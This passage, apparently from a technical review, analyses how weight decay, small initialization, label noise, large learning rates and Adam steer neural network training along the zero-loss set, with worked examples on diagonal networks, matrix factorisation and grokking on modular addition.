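While s is large, the factor sᵖ lets a tiny change in direction fit all the data. The gradients ∇f(w̄, x) hardly change, so the network behaves like a linear model with these gradients as its inputs. This model is a kernel predictor whose kernel is the neural tangent kernel. The approximation fails when s falls to about 1, at t = (log α)/λ.

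The precise results hold as α tends to infinity. For any constant c between 0 and 1, the network's predictions at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ match those of a linear model on the gradient inputs, which is the minimum-norm fit in regression and the maximum-margin classifier in classification. At some time between (log α)/λ and (1 + c)(log α)/λ, the weights are close to a stationary point of the smallest-norm problem for the network itself. In classification, this holds for the direction of the weights.

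We can follow the change exactly in a small regression problem. We train the diagonal network f = Σₖ(uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ, with all weights starting at α, on the same single example as before, x = (1, 2), y = 2. At every moment the coefficients are βₖ = 2s² sinh(a xₖ), where a is the same for both. For small λ, the condition β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 determines a. The early solution is (0.4, 0.8), the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and the final one is (0, 1), the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

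| Time, as a multiple of (log α)/λ | β₁ when α = 100 | β₁ when α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| 1.2 | 0.305 | 0.062 |
| 1.5 | 0.097 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.000001 |

Lyu and colleagues call the transition sharp, and in these units it does get sharper as α grows. In ordinary time it doesn't, because β₁ takes about 2.3/λ to fall from 0.394 to 0.097 for both values of α. A larger α only delays the transition, and the delay grows logarithmically with α.

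Their experiments show the same pattern. In one, a diagonal network was trained to classify 256 points with 100,000 coordinates each, of which only three determined the label. Standard bounds suggest that the number of examples needed is proportional to 3 × 100,000 for a classifier with a large Euclidean margin, and to 3² × log 100,000, or about 100, for one with a large ℓ1 margin. The network fitted the training points quickly but generalised poorly for a long time before reaching 100% test accuracy.

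The misgrokking example uses 32 points drawn from two classes separated by a wide Euclidean gap, which suits the early solution. Test accuracy dropped from 100% to nearly 50% as the network moved toward a large ℓ1 margin.

They also trained a factorised matrix to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. Their theorem implies that the kernel predictor gives zero for every unobserved entry whose mirror image across the diagonal is also unobserved. The table has rank one, which favours the later solution. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, training loss fell within about ten steps, and test loss dropped after about a million. The formula (log α)/(ηλ) gives 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed time. Some gap is expected, since α = 10 is far from infinite and the change itself takes several multiples of 1/(ηλ) = 100,000 steps.

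### How the guarantees differ

The theorems of Lyu and colleagues for classification give a time for the change between the two solutions but do not describe the path. They also do not guarantee that the weights stay near the stationary point after reaching it. Lyu and colleagues prove a stronger result for matrix completion. Given enough observed entries, gradient flow from a slightly randomised start converges to a global minimum of the penalised loss, close to the true matrix.

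The two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues gives the path, and it needs neither homogeneity nor large starting weights. But it fixes the starting weights before λ shrinks, whereas Lyu and colleagues let the scale α of the starting weights grow as λ shrinks. The change then happens at τ = λt = log α, which for large enough α is later than any fixed interval of τ that the theorem covers.

In the diagonal example, the formula for βₖ at a fixed α traces the steepest-descent path on the norm, and increasing α lengthens the early part of that path, where the predictions barely change. No comparable theorem gives the path under cross-entropy.

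Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) describe grokking as a transition from "lazy" to "rich" training, without reference to the norm. A lazy network behaves like the linear model above, with fixed gradients as its inputs, while a rich one changes the features it computes from the data. According to Lyu and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues could control how long the lazy stage lasted by rescaling the network's output. Test accuracy during that stage depended on how well the initial kernel suited the task.

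Kumar and colleagues stress that grokking can occur without weight decay. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' results, where weight decay is one force that ends the lazy stage. The lazy-to-rich account is broader because it describes what changes in the network without specifying the cause. It also doesn't imply any particular change in the norm, which can rise during the transition if the network trains on cross-entropy.

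## Training without weight decay

Gradient descent might lead to small weights even without weight decay, in which case weight decay would have little additional effect. In linear regression, it does so when the weights start at zero. A neural network can't be trained from exactly zero, because the gradient of a product of weights is zero there, but its weights can start very close to zero.

### Starting close to zero

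Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, learned a symmetric matrix X = UUᵀ from linear measurements ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = yᵢ. U is square, so the factorisation does not limit the rank of X. The nuclear norm of X equals ‖U‖², so the minimum-norm solution is the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They conjectured that here too, gradient flow reaches this smallest value exactly in the limit as the starting weights tend to zero. In one experiment, they took 300 measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank two, which has 1,275 independent entries. Gradient descent with small steps from ‖U‖ = 0.0001 recovered the matrix well, and the nuclear norm of its solution almost matched the smallest possible value.

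The argument is simplest for one measurement matrix A with a positive target. From the start X = αI, gradient flow gives X = α exp(2sA), where s is a number that grows during training. Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a, X has size α exp(2sa). If α is tiny, s must become large before X fits the measurement, and by then X is much larger along the direction with the largest a than along any other. This direction also contributes the most to the measurement per unit of nuclear norm, so the fit with the smallest nuclear norm uses it alone.

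Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for several measurements when the matrices Aᵢ commute, because commuting matrices share their eigenvectors. If they don't commute, the order in which the flow applies them matters, and X can slowly move in directions that no combination of the measurements produces. A proof for this case would have to use the particular sequence of training errors.

In the commuting case the problem reduces to a diagonal network, and Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out what this network prefers for every starting scale. Take f = Σₖ(uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ again, with all weights starting at α. Gradient flow multiplies uₖ and vₖ by opposite factors, so their product stays at α², and the coefficients are

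βₖ = 2α² sinh(aₖ),

where the vector a is a combination of the training inputs. Equivalently, the vector with entries arcsinh(βₖ/2α²) is a combination of the training inputs. This is exactly the condition for β to minimise, among all perfect fits, a function Q whose slope in each coefficient is arcsinh(βₖ/2α²). Since Q is convex, the condition is also sufficient.

When α is large, the slope is nearly proportional to βₖ, so Q behaves like the sum of squares. When α is very small, the slope is about log(1/α²) + log|βₖ| for positive βₖ. The first term dominates and is the same for every coefficient, so Q behaves like the ℓ1 norm. The squared norm of the weights, Σₖ√(βₖ² + 4α⁴), also tends to the ℓ1 norm as α shrinks. Gradient flow from a very small initialization therefore ends close to the minimum-norm solution without any weight decay.

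Weak weight decay shrinks the effective initialization scale α as exp(−λt), so in the slow phase the network passes through the solutions that gradient flow without weight decay would reach from smaller and smaller initializations.

How small the initial weights must be depends on the data. With the single example x = (1, 2), y = 2, the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution is β = (0, 1), and gradient flow from α = 0.01 ends with β₁ ≈ 0.01. With x = (1, 1.1), y = 1.1, the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution is still (0, 1), but a fit that uses only the first input has an ℓ1 norm only 10% larger. Reaching β₁ ≈ 0.01 now requires α ≈ 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that initial weights exponentially small in the number of inputs are enough to get close to the smallest ℓ1 norm, while polynomially large ones are enough to get close to the smallest sum of squares. They suggest this is why experiments on matrix factorisation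 had trouble showing the limiting behaviour clearly.

In classification, the influence of the initial weights fades during training. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), long enough training therefore produces the same preference among solutions as small initial weights do, whatever the initial scale.

### Low rank instead of low norm

The conjecture is false when the measurements don't commute. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a symmetric 4 × 4 counterexample, with observed entries X₁₃ = 1, X₁₄ = R and X₂₃ = R. One perfect fit has rank two and nuclear norm 4R. Another is xxᵀ with x = (1, R, 1, R), which has rank one and nuclear norm 2R² + 2. For R = 100, the norms are 400 and 20,002, and gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialization converges to the rank-one fit, which has the larger norm.

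While U is tiny, the errors hardly change and each direction of U grows exponentially at its own rate. The fastest-growing direction is the top eigenvector of the matrix that has the observed values and zeros elsewhere. This eigenvector has the form (a, b, a, b), with a and b positive. If U starts small enough, it has essentially rank one by the time it is large enough to change the errors noticeably. The flow preserves the form (a, b, a, b), so the vector can fit the data only at a = 1 and b = R. Once it does, the errors vanish and the other directions stop growing.

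For R = 100, the second-fastest direction grows only 1% more slowly than the fastest, so U would have to start at about 10⁻²⁰⁰ to keep the second a hundred times smaller than the first. From any practical starting size, the two directions grow together, and the result is probably close to the rank-two matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. An experiment could therefore support the conjecture on a problem where it is false.

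The preference for low rank can be useful. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reports experiments in which factorised models recovered matrices better than nuclear-norm minimisation. If the true 4 × 4 matrix had rank one, gradient flow from infinitesimal initial weights could find it, but weight decay would then tend to move the weights toward the rank-two matrix, which can be factorised with a smaller weight norm.

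Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case where fitting the data sends every norm to infinity. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix W with W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1, W₂₂ = 0, and W₁₁ missing. Every perfect fit has determinant −1, and the nuclear norm is smallest at W₁₁ = 0.

They write W as a product of two or more matrices and start with neighbouring factors balanced. Each singular value of W then changes at a rate proportional to a power of itself, and that power is at least one, so no singular value can reach zero in finite time. The determinant therefore keeps its sign. If it starts positive, we always have

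W₁₁W₂₂ > W₁₂W₂₁.

As the loss falls, the right-hand side tends to 1 and W₂₂ tends to 0, so W₁₁ must tend to infinity. For example, when the loss is 0.00005, every observed entry is within 0.01 of its target, so W₁₁ is at least 0.99²/0.01, or about 98.

The determinant starts positive in half of all runs under common random initialisations, because flipping the sign of one row flips the sign of the determinant. Using a smaller initialisation doesn't change this. During training, W gets ever closer to a rank-one matrix, so Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes the bias of gradient descent better than low norm does.

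The example does not depend on an exact zero in the data. If W₂₂ = 0.01, a perfect fit with a positive determinant needs W₁₁ above 100, while the smallest nuclear norm, 2, occurs at W₁₁ = 0.01. The weights can then approach a finite limit, but with a norm about fifty times larger than necessary. With W₂₂ = 0, the unregularised path is unbounded, so the two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not apply.

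### A single ReLU unit

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that there is no other function of the weights that gradient descent minimises, even for a single unit f(w, x) = max(0, wᵀx) that starts at w = 0.

The proof uses three training examples: (3, −1, 0) with target 16, (4, 2, 0) with target 18, and (0, γ, γ) with target 0. For every γ ≥ 0, the weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit all three, and s = 0 gives the smallest norm. At the start, the first two examples push w₂ up. This switches the unit on for the third example, which pushes w₂ and w₃ down because its target is zero. Later w₂ becomes negative, the unit switches off for the third example, and w₃ stops changing, at 0 if γ = 0, about −0.04 if γ = 1 and about −0.21 if γ = 5.

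Suppose that gradient flow always ended at the perfect fit with the smallest value of some function R(w). The three end points fit all three datasets, so R must have the same value at each. Rotating all the inputs rotates the path, and scaling the targets scales it. Vardi and Shamir use these two operations to connect any two non-zero weight vectors through a chain of comparisons. R must therefore be constant except possibly at zero, so minimizing it doesn't favor any non-zero solution over another. The argument doesn't exclude a function that also depends on the training data.

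They also proved that gradient flow approximately minimizes the norm. For a unit with a non-decreasing activation function, the distance from w to any perfect fit never increases during training. If gradient flow starts at zero and reaches a perfect fit, the norm of that fit is at most twice the smallest possible, by the triangle inequality. In their examples the norm is much closer to the minimum, exceeding it by less than 0.1% at s = −0.21. Weight decay would remove this excess by shrinking w₃ to zero, since the third example no longer affects w₃.

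For a unit with a trainable output weight, f = v·max(0, wᵀx), they conclude that the only preference that can be written as a function of the weights is for the two layers to have equal norms. The proof assumes a property of the points where training ends, which they checked only in simulations.

### Noise in the labels

Label noise, which adds random errors with mean zero and variance δ² to the labels at every step, keeps the weights moving after they reach a perfect fit. The noise pushes the weights off the zero-loss set, and the loss pulls them back. Both effects are strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest, so in equilibrium the weights jitter with the same variance, about ηδ²/2, in every direction perpendicular to the set.

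This jitter raises the average loss by half the variance times the sum of the curvatures in these directions. That sum is the trace of the Hessian, tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries. Gradient descent therefore behaves as if the loss contained the extra term

(ηδ²/4)·tr(H),

and the weights drift along the set toward a smaller trace.

Reaching the zero-loss set takes about 1/η steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The drift along the set is only of order η² per step, so moving a fixed distance takes about 1/η² steps. At η = 0.001, these are roughly a thousand and a million steps. Blanc and colleagues proved in 2020 that label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian, but their analysis covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4. That distance vanishes as η tends to zero. Li and colleagues used Katzenberger's theorem to follow the drift for the full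 1/η² steps. As η tends to zero, the drift becomes steepest descent on the trace within the zero-loss set. If the noise instead has equal strength in every parameter, the weights wander randomly along the set while they drift toward a smaller product of the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues.

At a perfect fit, H = JᵀJ, so the trace of H is the sum of the squared derivatives of every training output with respect to every parameter. We can compare this sum directly with the squared norm.

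For the network f = w₁w₂x with the example x = 1, y = 1, the derivatives of f with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂ and w₁, so the trace is w₁² + w₂², which is the squared norm. Label noise and weight decay then have the same effect. If the training error, including the label noise, is r, one update multiplies D = w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²r². Averaged over the noise, D shrinks by a fraction of about η²δ² per step, while weight decay shrinks it by about 2ηλ, so the noise acts like weight decay of strength ηδ²/2. At η = 0.01, label noise with δ = 0.45 moves the weights about as fast as weight decay with λ = 0.001.

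**Three factors.** For f = w₁w₂w₃x with the same example, the derivative with respect to wᵢ is 1/wᵢ on the zero-loss set, so the trace is Σᵢ1/wᵢ². The trace and the squared norm both reach their minimum of 3 where all three weights have size 1, but label noise and weight decay take different paths to those points. At w = (2, 1, 0.5), the trace and the squared norm both equal 5.25, and their directions of steepest descent along the zero-loss set are 39° apart. Weight decay shrinks w₁² − w₂² and w₂² − w₃² at the same relative rate. Label noise shrinks the first at a relative rate proportional to w₃² and the second at one proportional to w₁², which is 16 times faster at this point.

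The norm still falls all the way under label noise in this example. The product of the two projected gradients, up to a positive factor, is

3·Σᵢ1/wᵢ⁴ − (Σᵢ1/wᵢ²)²,

which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality keeps from being negative. A falling norm, even one that falls to its minimum, is therefore not evidence that the path is steepest descent on the norm.

In a linear model, the derivatives are the training inputs, so the trace is constant and label noise causes no drift. In Musat's two-weight example, label noise would leave the weights jittering around (0, 2) forever.

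Label noise can increase the norm of the weights. In the diagonal network f = Σₖ(uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ with one training example, the trace is 4Σₖxₖ²(uₖ² + vₖ²), which counts the weights on large inputs more heavily. For x = (1, 2), y = 2, the fit β = (0, 1) has the smallest squared norm, 1, and trace 16. The fit (2, 0) has squared norm 2 and the smallest trace, 8. Gradient flow from α = 0.01 ends very near the first fit. Label noise would then slowly move the weights to the second, doubling the squared norm.

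This conflict disappears when all inputs have the same size. Li and colleagues studied the same network with random ±1 inputs, where the trace is proportional to the squared norm, and with Gaussian inputs. They prove that if the true rule has κ non-zero coefficients among d inputs, gradient descent with label noise recovers it from about κ log d examples, starting from almost anywhere. With large starting weights and no label noise, gradient descent behaves like a linear model. Its expected test error with n examples is then at least (1 − n/d) times the error of always predicting zero, or at least 90% of that error with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs.

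### Large steps

Gradient descent can also move along the zero-loss set without noise if its steps are large. Near a minimum with curvature h in some direction, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the distance grows. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at a perfect fit whose sharpness, here the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is above 2/η. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found in experiments on neural networks that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They called this the edge of stability.

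This limit lowers the norm of the two-factor network. Starting from (2, 0), gradient flow ends at a squared norm of 4.47, which is also the sharpness there. With a step size above 2/4.47, or about 0.45, gradient descent can't settle at that point. At η = 0.6, it can settle only where the squared norm is at most 3.3.

In larger networks the effect is usually the opposite. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent from the same small initial weights, changed only the learning rate, and stopped each run at the same training loss. They trained their basic network, which had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, on 5,000 images, and also tested convolutional networks, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer.

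Below a critical learning rate, the final norm and sharpness hardly depended on the learning rate η and matched those of gradient flow. Above it, the sharpness fell roughly in proportion to 1/η and the norm rose. The critical rate was about 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches before the loss threshold. We would expect this if the sharpness limit of 2/η only matters once gradient flow would exceed it.

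The diagonal network with x = (1, 2), y = 2 shows how the trade-off arises. With one training example the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the sharpness equals the trace. We can calculate the smallest norm among the perfect fits that remain available at each step size:

| Step size η | Highest sharpness allowed | Available fit β with the smallest norm | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
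| 0.1 | 20 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 0.15 | 13.3 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 10 | (1.5, 0.25) | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 8 | (2, 0) | 2 |

These are limits on where gradient descent can settle, and it may settle at a fit with a larger norm than the minimum. They also apply to training with a little weight decay. At η = 0.2, the minimum-norm solution is unstable, so the weights can't settle there even with weight decay, however long training continues.

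Large steps also affect which of the stable fits gradient descent reaches. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) separates two effects in diagonal networks with coefficients βₖ = uₖvₖ. The first, called the Gain, arises because a finite step multiplies uₖ² − vₖ², the conserved quantity that measures the starting scale, by 1 − η²gₖ², where gₖ is the slope of the loss in βₖ. Coefficients with larger past gradients therefore behave as if they had started at a smaller scale, and they are penalised more heavily in the function that training minimises. The coefficients that matter for the true rule often have the largest gradients, so the Gain tends to favour solutions that spread the weight over other coefficients.

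The second effect, the Drift, adds a term to that function that is linear in β. Each step changes this term by about ⅔(ηgₖ)³, so it builds up while the gradient keeps the same sign and cancels when the gradient alternates in sign. The Gain depends on the square of the gradient, so it keeps growing in both cases.

In a worked example by Sanyal and colleagues, three coefficients must fit two equations. The sparse solution is (0, 0, 3.1) and the dense one is about (2.19, 2.19, 0). At a learning rate of 0.3, training ended closer to the sparse solution, which they attribute to the Drift offsetting much of the Gain. At 0.4, training oscillated at the edge of stability and put more weight on the first two coefficients.

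Stability alone explains part of this difference. Their formula gives the sparse solution a sharpness of at least 6.2. The limit 2/η is 6.7 at a learning rate of 0.3 but only 5 at 0.4, so at 0.4 gradient descent could not have settled at the sparse solution, regardless of the Gain and Drift. The two effects are more useful for explaining which stable solution gradient descent reaches when there are several. Sanyal and colleagues also measured analogous quantities in a small Vision Transformer and saw the Drift level off early while the Gain kept growing, but they call this test only suggestive.

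### Adam

Most recent networks train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent root-mean-square size of its gradient. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extended the analysis of noise-driven drift to Adam and several related optimisers. The time scale is still about 1/η² steps. Under label noise, however, Adam comes to rest at stationary points of

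Σⱼ√Hⱼⱼ

on the zero-loss set, rather than of the trace ΣⱼHⱼⱼ.

The square root comes from Adam's scaling. Label noise gives weight j a gradient with variance proportional to Hⱼⱼ, so Adam divides that weight's steps by a multiple of √Hⱼⱼ. This also changes how much each curvature contributes to the drift. The gradient of the trace is the sum of the gradients of the Hⱼⱼ, and dividing each one by √Hⱼⱼ gives twice the gradient of √Hⱼⱼ. Momentum does not change the result.

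For two weights with product 1, Adam's measure is |w₁| + |w₂|, and for three weights with product 1 it is Σᵢ1/|wᵢ|. Both are smallest when every weight has size 1, which is also where the norm is smallest. In a linear model the measure is constant, so again there is no drift.

In a diagonal network with ±1 inputs, the trace favours a small sum of |βₖ|, while Adam's measure favours a small sum of √|βₖ|, which promotes sparsity more strongly. In an experiment with 10,000 inputs, of which 50 mattered, Adam's test loss dropped sharply toward zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the training set grew.

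Adam did worse than SGD in matrix factorisation. With two and with five factors, it reached a smaller value of the measure it implicitly minimises, the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, but a larger trace and a higher test error. Low rank does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but the Hessian's diagonal entries do, so minimising this sum need not favour low rank.

The theory assumes that Adam averages squared gradients over about 1/η² steps, so that its scaling of the updates changes as slowly as the weights drift. It also leaves out weight decay, including the decoupled kind usually used with Adam.

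## Direct tests of the predicted path in small networks

Weight decay, label noise and large steps can all move the weights along the zero-loss set, and in some networks each of them lowers the norm. Telling them apart requires tracking where the weights go. At many points during training, Musat compared the direction the theory predicts with the direction the weights actually moved.

### Comparing two directions

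Musat's networks learned addition modulo 11. Each number is represented by a one-hot vector, which has 11 entries that are all zero except for a one at that number's position. The input is the sum of the two numbers' vectors, and the target is the vector for the answer. Each network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and no biases, so it had 2 × 11 × 128 = 2,816 weights. Musat trained five networks from different random starts with squared loss, full-batch gradient descent, a learning rate of 1 and no momentum. The penalty was 0.0001‖w‖², which corresponds to λ = 0.0002.

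Musat reports 77 input pairs, but the accompanying formula, n(n + 1)/2, gives 66 for n = 11. Seven pairs form the test set, so if 66 is right, 59 remain for training. Each training pair has 11 outputs, which makes 649 equations. These leave 2,167 tangent directions if the rows of the Jacobian are linearly independent.

The predicted direction is that of −Pw, where P is again the projection onto the tangent directions.

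To calculate P we need a point on the zero-loss set, and weight decay keeps the weights slightly off it. Musat therefore continued training from the current weights for 100 steps without weight decay, using momentum of 0.9 to speed this up, and treated the result as a perfect fit. The Jacobian J at that point gives the direction

−(I − J⁺J)w, where J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹.

(Musat's paper has (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ for J⁺, but JᵀJ is not invertible when there are more weights than equations.)

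Musat measured the actual movement as the difference between the current weights and the weights ten steps earlier. A single step can be mostly a bounce across the zero-loss set. If the weights switch sides at every step, they are back on the same side after ten steps, and most of the bounce cancels.

The cosine of the angle between the two directions peaks during the delayed generalisation. Musat plots the curve but gives no values in the text. We would expect a peak there because the loss gradient drives the movement early in training, and near the end Pw shrinks toward zero, so even a little leftover jitter can hide the predicted movement.

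With seven test pairs, test accuracy can change only in steps of 14 percentage points, so Musat mainly tracks the test loss. The experiment is therefore much more informative about the path than about generalisation.

### What counts as a high cosine

Beating a random direction, the usual baseline for a cosine in many dimensions, means little because nobody proposes that the weights move at random. Two random directions in 2,816 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2,816, or 0.019, so even a cosine of 0.1 would be far outside what chance produces.

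A better baseline is plain shrinkage, in which the weights move straight toward the origin regardless of the fit. Its cosine with the predicted direction is ‖Pw‖/‖w‖, which would be √(2,167/2,816) ≈ 0.88 if the weights were spread evenly over all directions. The baseline also changes during training. In the network f = w₁w₂x with λ = 0.001, it falls from 0.89 at the start of the slow phase to 0.26 at t = 1,000, so a high cosine late in the slow phase is stronger evidence for the predicted path than the same value earlier.

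Another force could produce a high cosine. In the three-factor network under label noise, at the point (2, 1, 0.5), the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian fastest was 39° from the direction that lowers the norm fastest, a cosine of 0.78. The cosine needs to be close to 1 to rule out such alternatives. Even at 0.9, the angle is 26°, and 19% of the squared movement is in other directions.

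Some of the agreement also follows directly from the update rule. Each step adds −η∇L(w) − ηλw to the weights, and the tangent part of the decay term, −ηλPw, points in the predicted direction in any network. The cosine falls short of 1 only because the loss gradient can fail to cancel the rest of the decay term or can push the weights along the zero-loss set. In the theorems for small weight decay, both errors vanish as λ tends to zero. Musat's experiment could help show whether that limit already describes a ReLU network trained with λ = 0.0002 and a learning rate of 1, but a peak in the cosine reported without its value is only partial evidence.

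### The error that remains after fitting

The cancellation can be tested separately, through the small training error that weight decay maintains after the fast phase. If e is the vector of training errors, the cancellation means that

Jᵀe ≈ −λ(I − P)w.

Multiplying by J removes the projection, because JP = 0, and gives

e ≈ −λ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jw.

If the network is homogeneous of order D, then Jw equals D times the outputs, and the outputs nearly equal the targets y. The error is therefore about −Dλ(JJᵀ)⁻¹y.

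Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, prove a version of this that does not need λ to be small, for homogeneous networks of degree D whose kernel JJᵀ stays fixed. If a part of the target lies along an eigenvector of JJᵀ with eigenvalue Λ, the fraction of it left as error is Dλ/(Λ + Dλ). In a two-layer network with λ = 0.0002, the error is 1% for a part with Λ = 0.04 and 9% for a part with Λ = 0.004. The relative error is largest for the parts of the target that the current features represent worst.

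In their 200-unit ReLU network, Xu, Lin and colleagues compared the measured error with the prediction of an equivalent formula, and the two converged during the fast phase. This confirms that the forces perpendicular to the zero-loss set balance, but it doesn't help identify the path along the set, because the balance is the same whichever way the weights are moving.

### Simulating the first layer alone

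In a second experiment, Musat moved the first layer's weights with a formula instead of training a network, and always set the second layer to the best possible one for the current first layer.

Write E for the first-layer weights, W for the second-layer weights, X for the training inputs and Y for the targets. The hidden activations are H = σ(XE), where σ is the activation function. A path through a space with thousands of dimensions is very unlikely to pass through the same E twice, so in principle W is a function of E along the path. That function is unknown, and Musat replaces it with the W that minimises the penalised loss. This gives a cost that depends on E alone:

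R(E) = min over W of ½‖HW − Y‖² + (λ/2)(‖E‖² + ‖W‖²).

Under this assumption, E follows gradient flow on R. Changing E also changes the best W, but this has no first-order effect on the cost because W is already at a minimum.

Finding the best W for a fixed E is ridge regression. Suppose there are more hidden units than training examples and the rows of H are linearly independent. As λ tends to zero, the best W is then the smallest one that fits exactly, W = HᵀAY with A = (HHᵀ)⁻¹. Its squared norm is tr(YᵀAY), so

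R(E) ≈ (λ/2)(‖E‖² + tr(YᵀAY)).

The first term pulls the first layer toward zero. The second favours hidden activations from which a small second layer can produce the targets. A small change dH changes A by −A(dH Hᵀ + H dHᵀ)A, so the gradient of ½tr(YᵀAY) with respect to H is −AYYᵀAH. Applying the chain rule through σ and measuring time in units of 1/λ gives

dE/dτ = Xᵀ[(AYYᵀAH) ⊙ σ′(XE)] − E,

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. (The last line of Musat's derivation has the opposite sign, but the simulation uses the correct one.)

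Since W = HᵀAY, the long product equals (AY)Wᵀ, and −λAY is the training error that weight decay leaves when the second layer is optimal. The first term is therefore the usual gradient of the loss divided by −λ.

Musat applied the formula to addition modulo 37 in a network with 512 hidden ReLU units, training on about 492 of the 703 pairs (70%) and advancing τ by 0.001 per step. Because there are almost as many training pairs as hidden units, HHᵀ is probably close to singular at random initialization. Fitting the data exactly then requires large second-layer weights, which makes poor early predictions more likely.

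The training loss was zero throughout, by construction. In five runs, test accuracy stayed at chance, about 3%, for the first 500 steps (τ = 0.5) and reached 100% after about 2,000 steps (τ = 2).

**Circles.** Earlier interpretability research had found that networks which learn modular addition place the numbers on circles, which form gradually after the network has fitted the training data. Musat looked for these circles by taking the discrete Fourier transform of the first-layer weights. For each frequency k from 1 to 18, the transform measures how the weights attached to the number j vary with cos(2πkj/37) and sin(2πkj/37), giving two vectors with one entry per hidden unit. If the two vectors are equally long and perpendicular, the numbers lie on a circle in the plane they span, with j at the angle 2πkj/37.

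A circle is useful because the sum of two vectors on it has a direction halfway between theirs. Up to sign, that direction depends only on (a + b) mod 37, which is what the second layer needs.

In the run Musat analysed, the paired vectors started out unequal in length and not perpendicular, and became nearly equal in length and perpendicular. The two vectors of a pair also came to have large entries for the same hidden units, while different frequencies relied on different units.

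On this task, reducing the norm while keeping a perfect fit is enough to turn random features into ones that generalise. Musat did not train a network alongside the simulation, so it remains unclear whether ordinary training follows the same path. In ordinary training on modular addition, Pracher and colleagues found that Fourier structure kept growing in the kernel JJᵀ of a two-layer ReLU network after the network had fitted the training examples. The features changed in a similar way, though not necessarily along the same path.

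The assumption about the second layer is hard to justify in the slow phase. Weight decay acts on both layers at the same rate λ, so the second layer does not have time to become optimal while the first stays fixed. At the start of the slow phase, the second layer still contains much of its random initialization, which weight decay removes only over a time of order 1/λ.

In the network f = w₁w₂x with target 1, Musat's approximation and the real slow phase both follow the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 toward the same end point, but w₁ moves 1 + w₂²/w₁² times as fast under the approximation. That makes it 6% faster at (2.06, 0.49) and about 19 times as fast at (0.49, 2.06). The step counts in the simulation are therefore not predictions for real training. In larger networks, the shape of the path can also differ.

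### Matrix completion and curve fitting

Boursier and colleagues did not calculate the predicted direction in their experiments. They tracked what the network computes.

The task in the first experiment was to recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three from half its entries. The model was a product UVᵀ of two 20 × 10 matrices with standard Gaussian starting values. Training ran for ten million steps with λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so a time of 1/λ = 1,000 corresponds to 100,000 steps.

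At time 1, the training loss was near zero, but the singular values of UVᵀ were large and the unseen entries were wrong. From about time 100, three of the singular values approached the true ones while the rest fell toward zero. By about time 10,000, UVᵀ matched the true matrix.

The norm also fell, but the singular values are better evidence. The two factors have 400 weights and must satisfy 200 equations, so a typical perfect fit has 200 independent directions tangent to the set of perfect fits. Half of these directions change no entry of UVᵀ, because multiplying U by any invertible 10 × 10 matrix G and V by the inverse of Gᵀ leaves the product the same. Moving in them can lower the norm but leaves every singular value of UVᵀ unchanged. The fall in the singular values therefore shows that the weights also moved in directions that change the unseen entries.

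The result supports the third claim, about the end point, in a case the proofs don't cover because the target is a singular point and the factors have fewer columns than the matrix. It is weaker evidence for steepest descent, because any method that ends at the same matrix gives the same three singular values. A stricter test would be to solve the steepest-descent equation from the same early fit and plot the solution's singular values next to the measured ones.

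The second experiment trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100 units on ten points between −2 and 2, taken from a curve made of three ReLU functions. The starting weights had a variance of 4, and λ was again 0.001. The network fitted the points by time 1 but predicted badly elsewhere. By about time 100,000, its function had only a few kinks and was much closer to the true curve, as we would expect if the norm penalty favours few kinks. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, but the snapshots show only the network's function, and many different paths through the weights could produce them.

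The third experiment, which used a diagonal linear network, could have allowed a much more precise test. The network had 61 features (a constant, 30 cosines and 30 sines), of which the target used three. With λ = 0.0001, it fitted its 12 training points by time 100 and had reached the minimum-norm solution, which recovered the target exactly, by about time 100,000.

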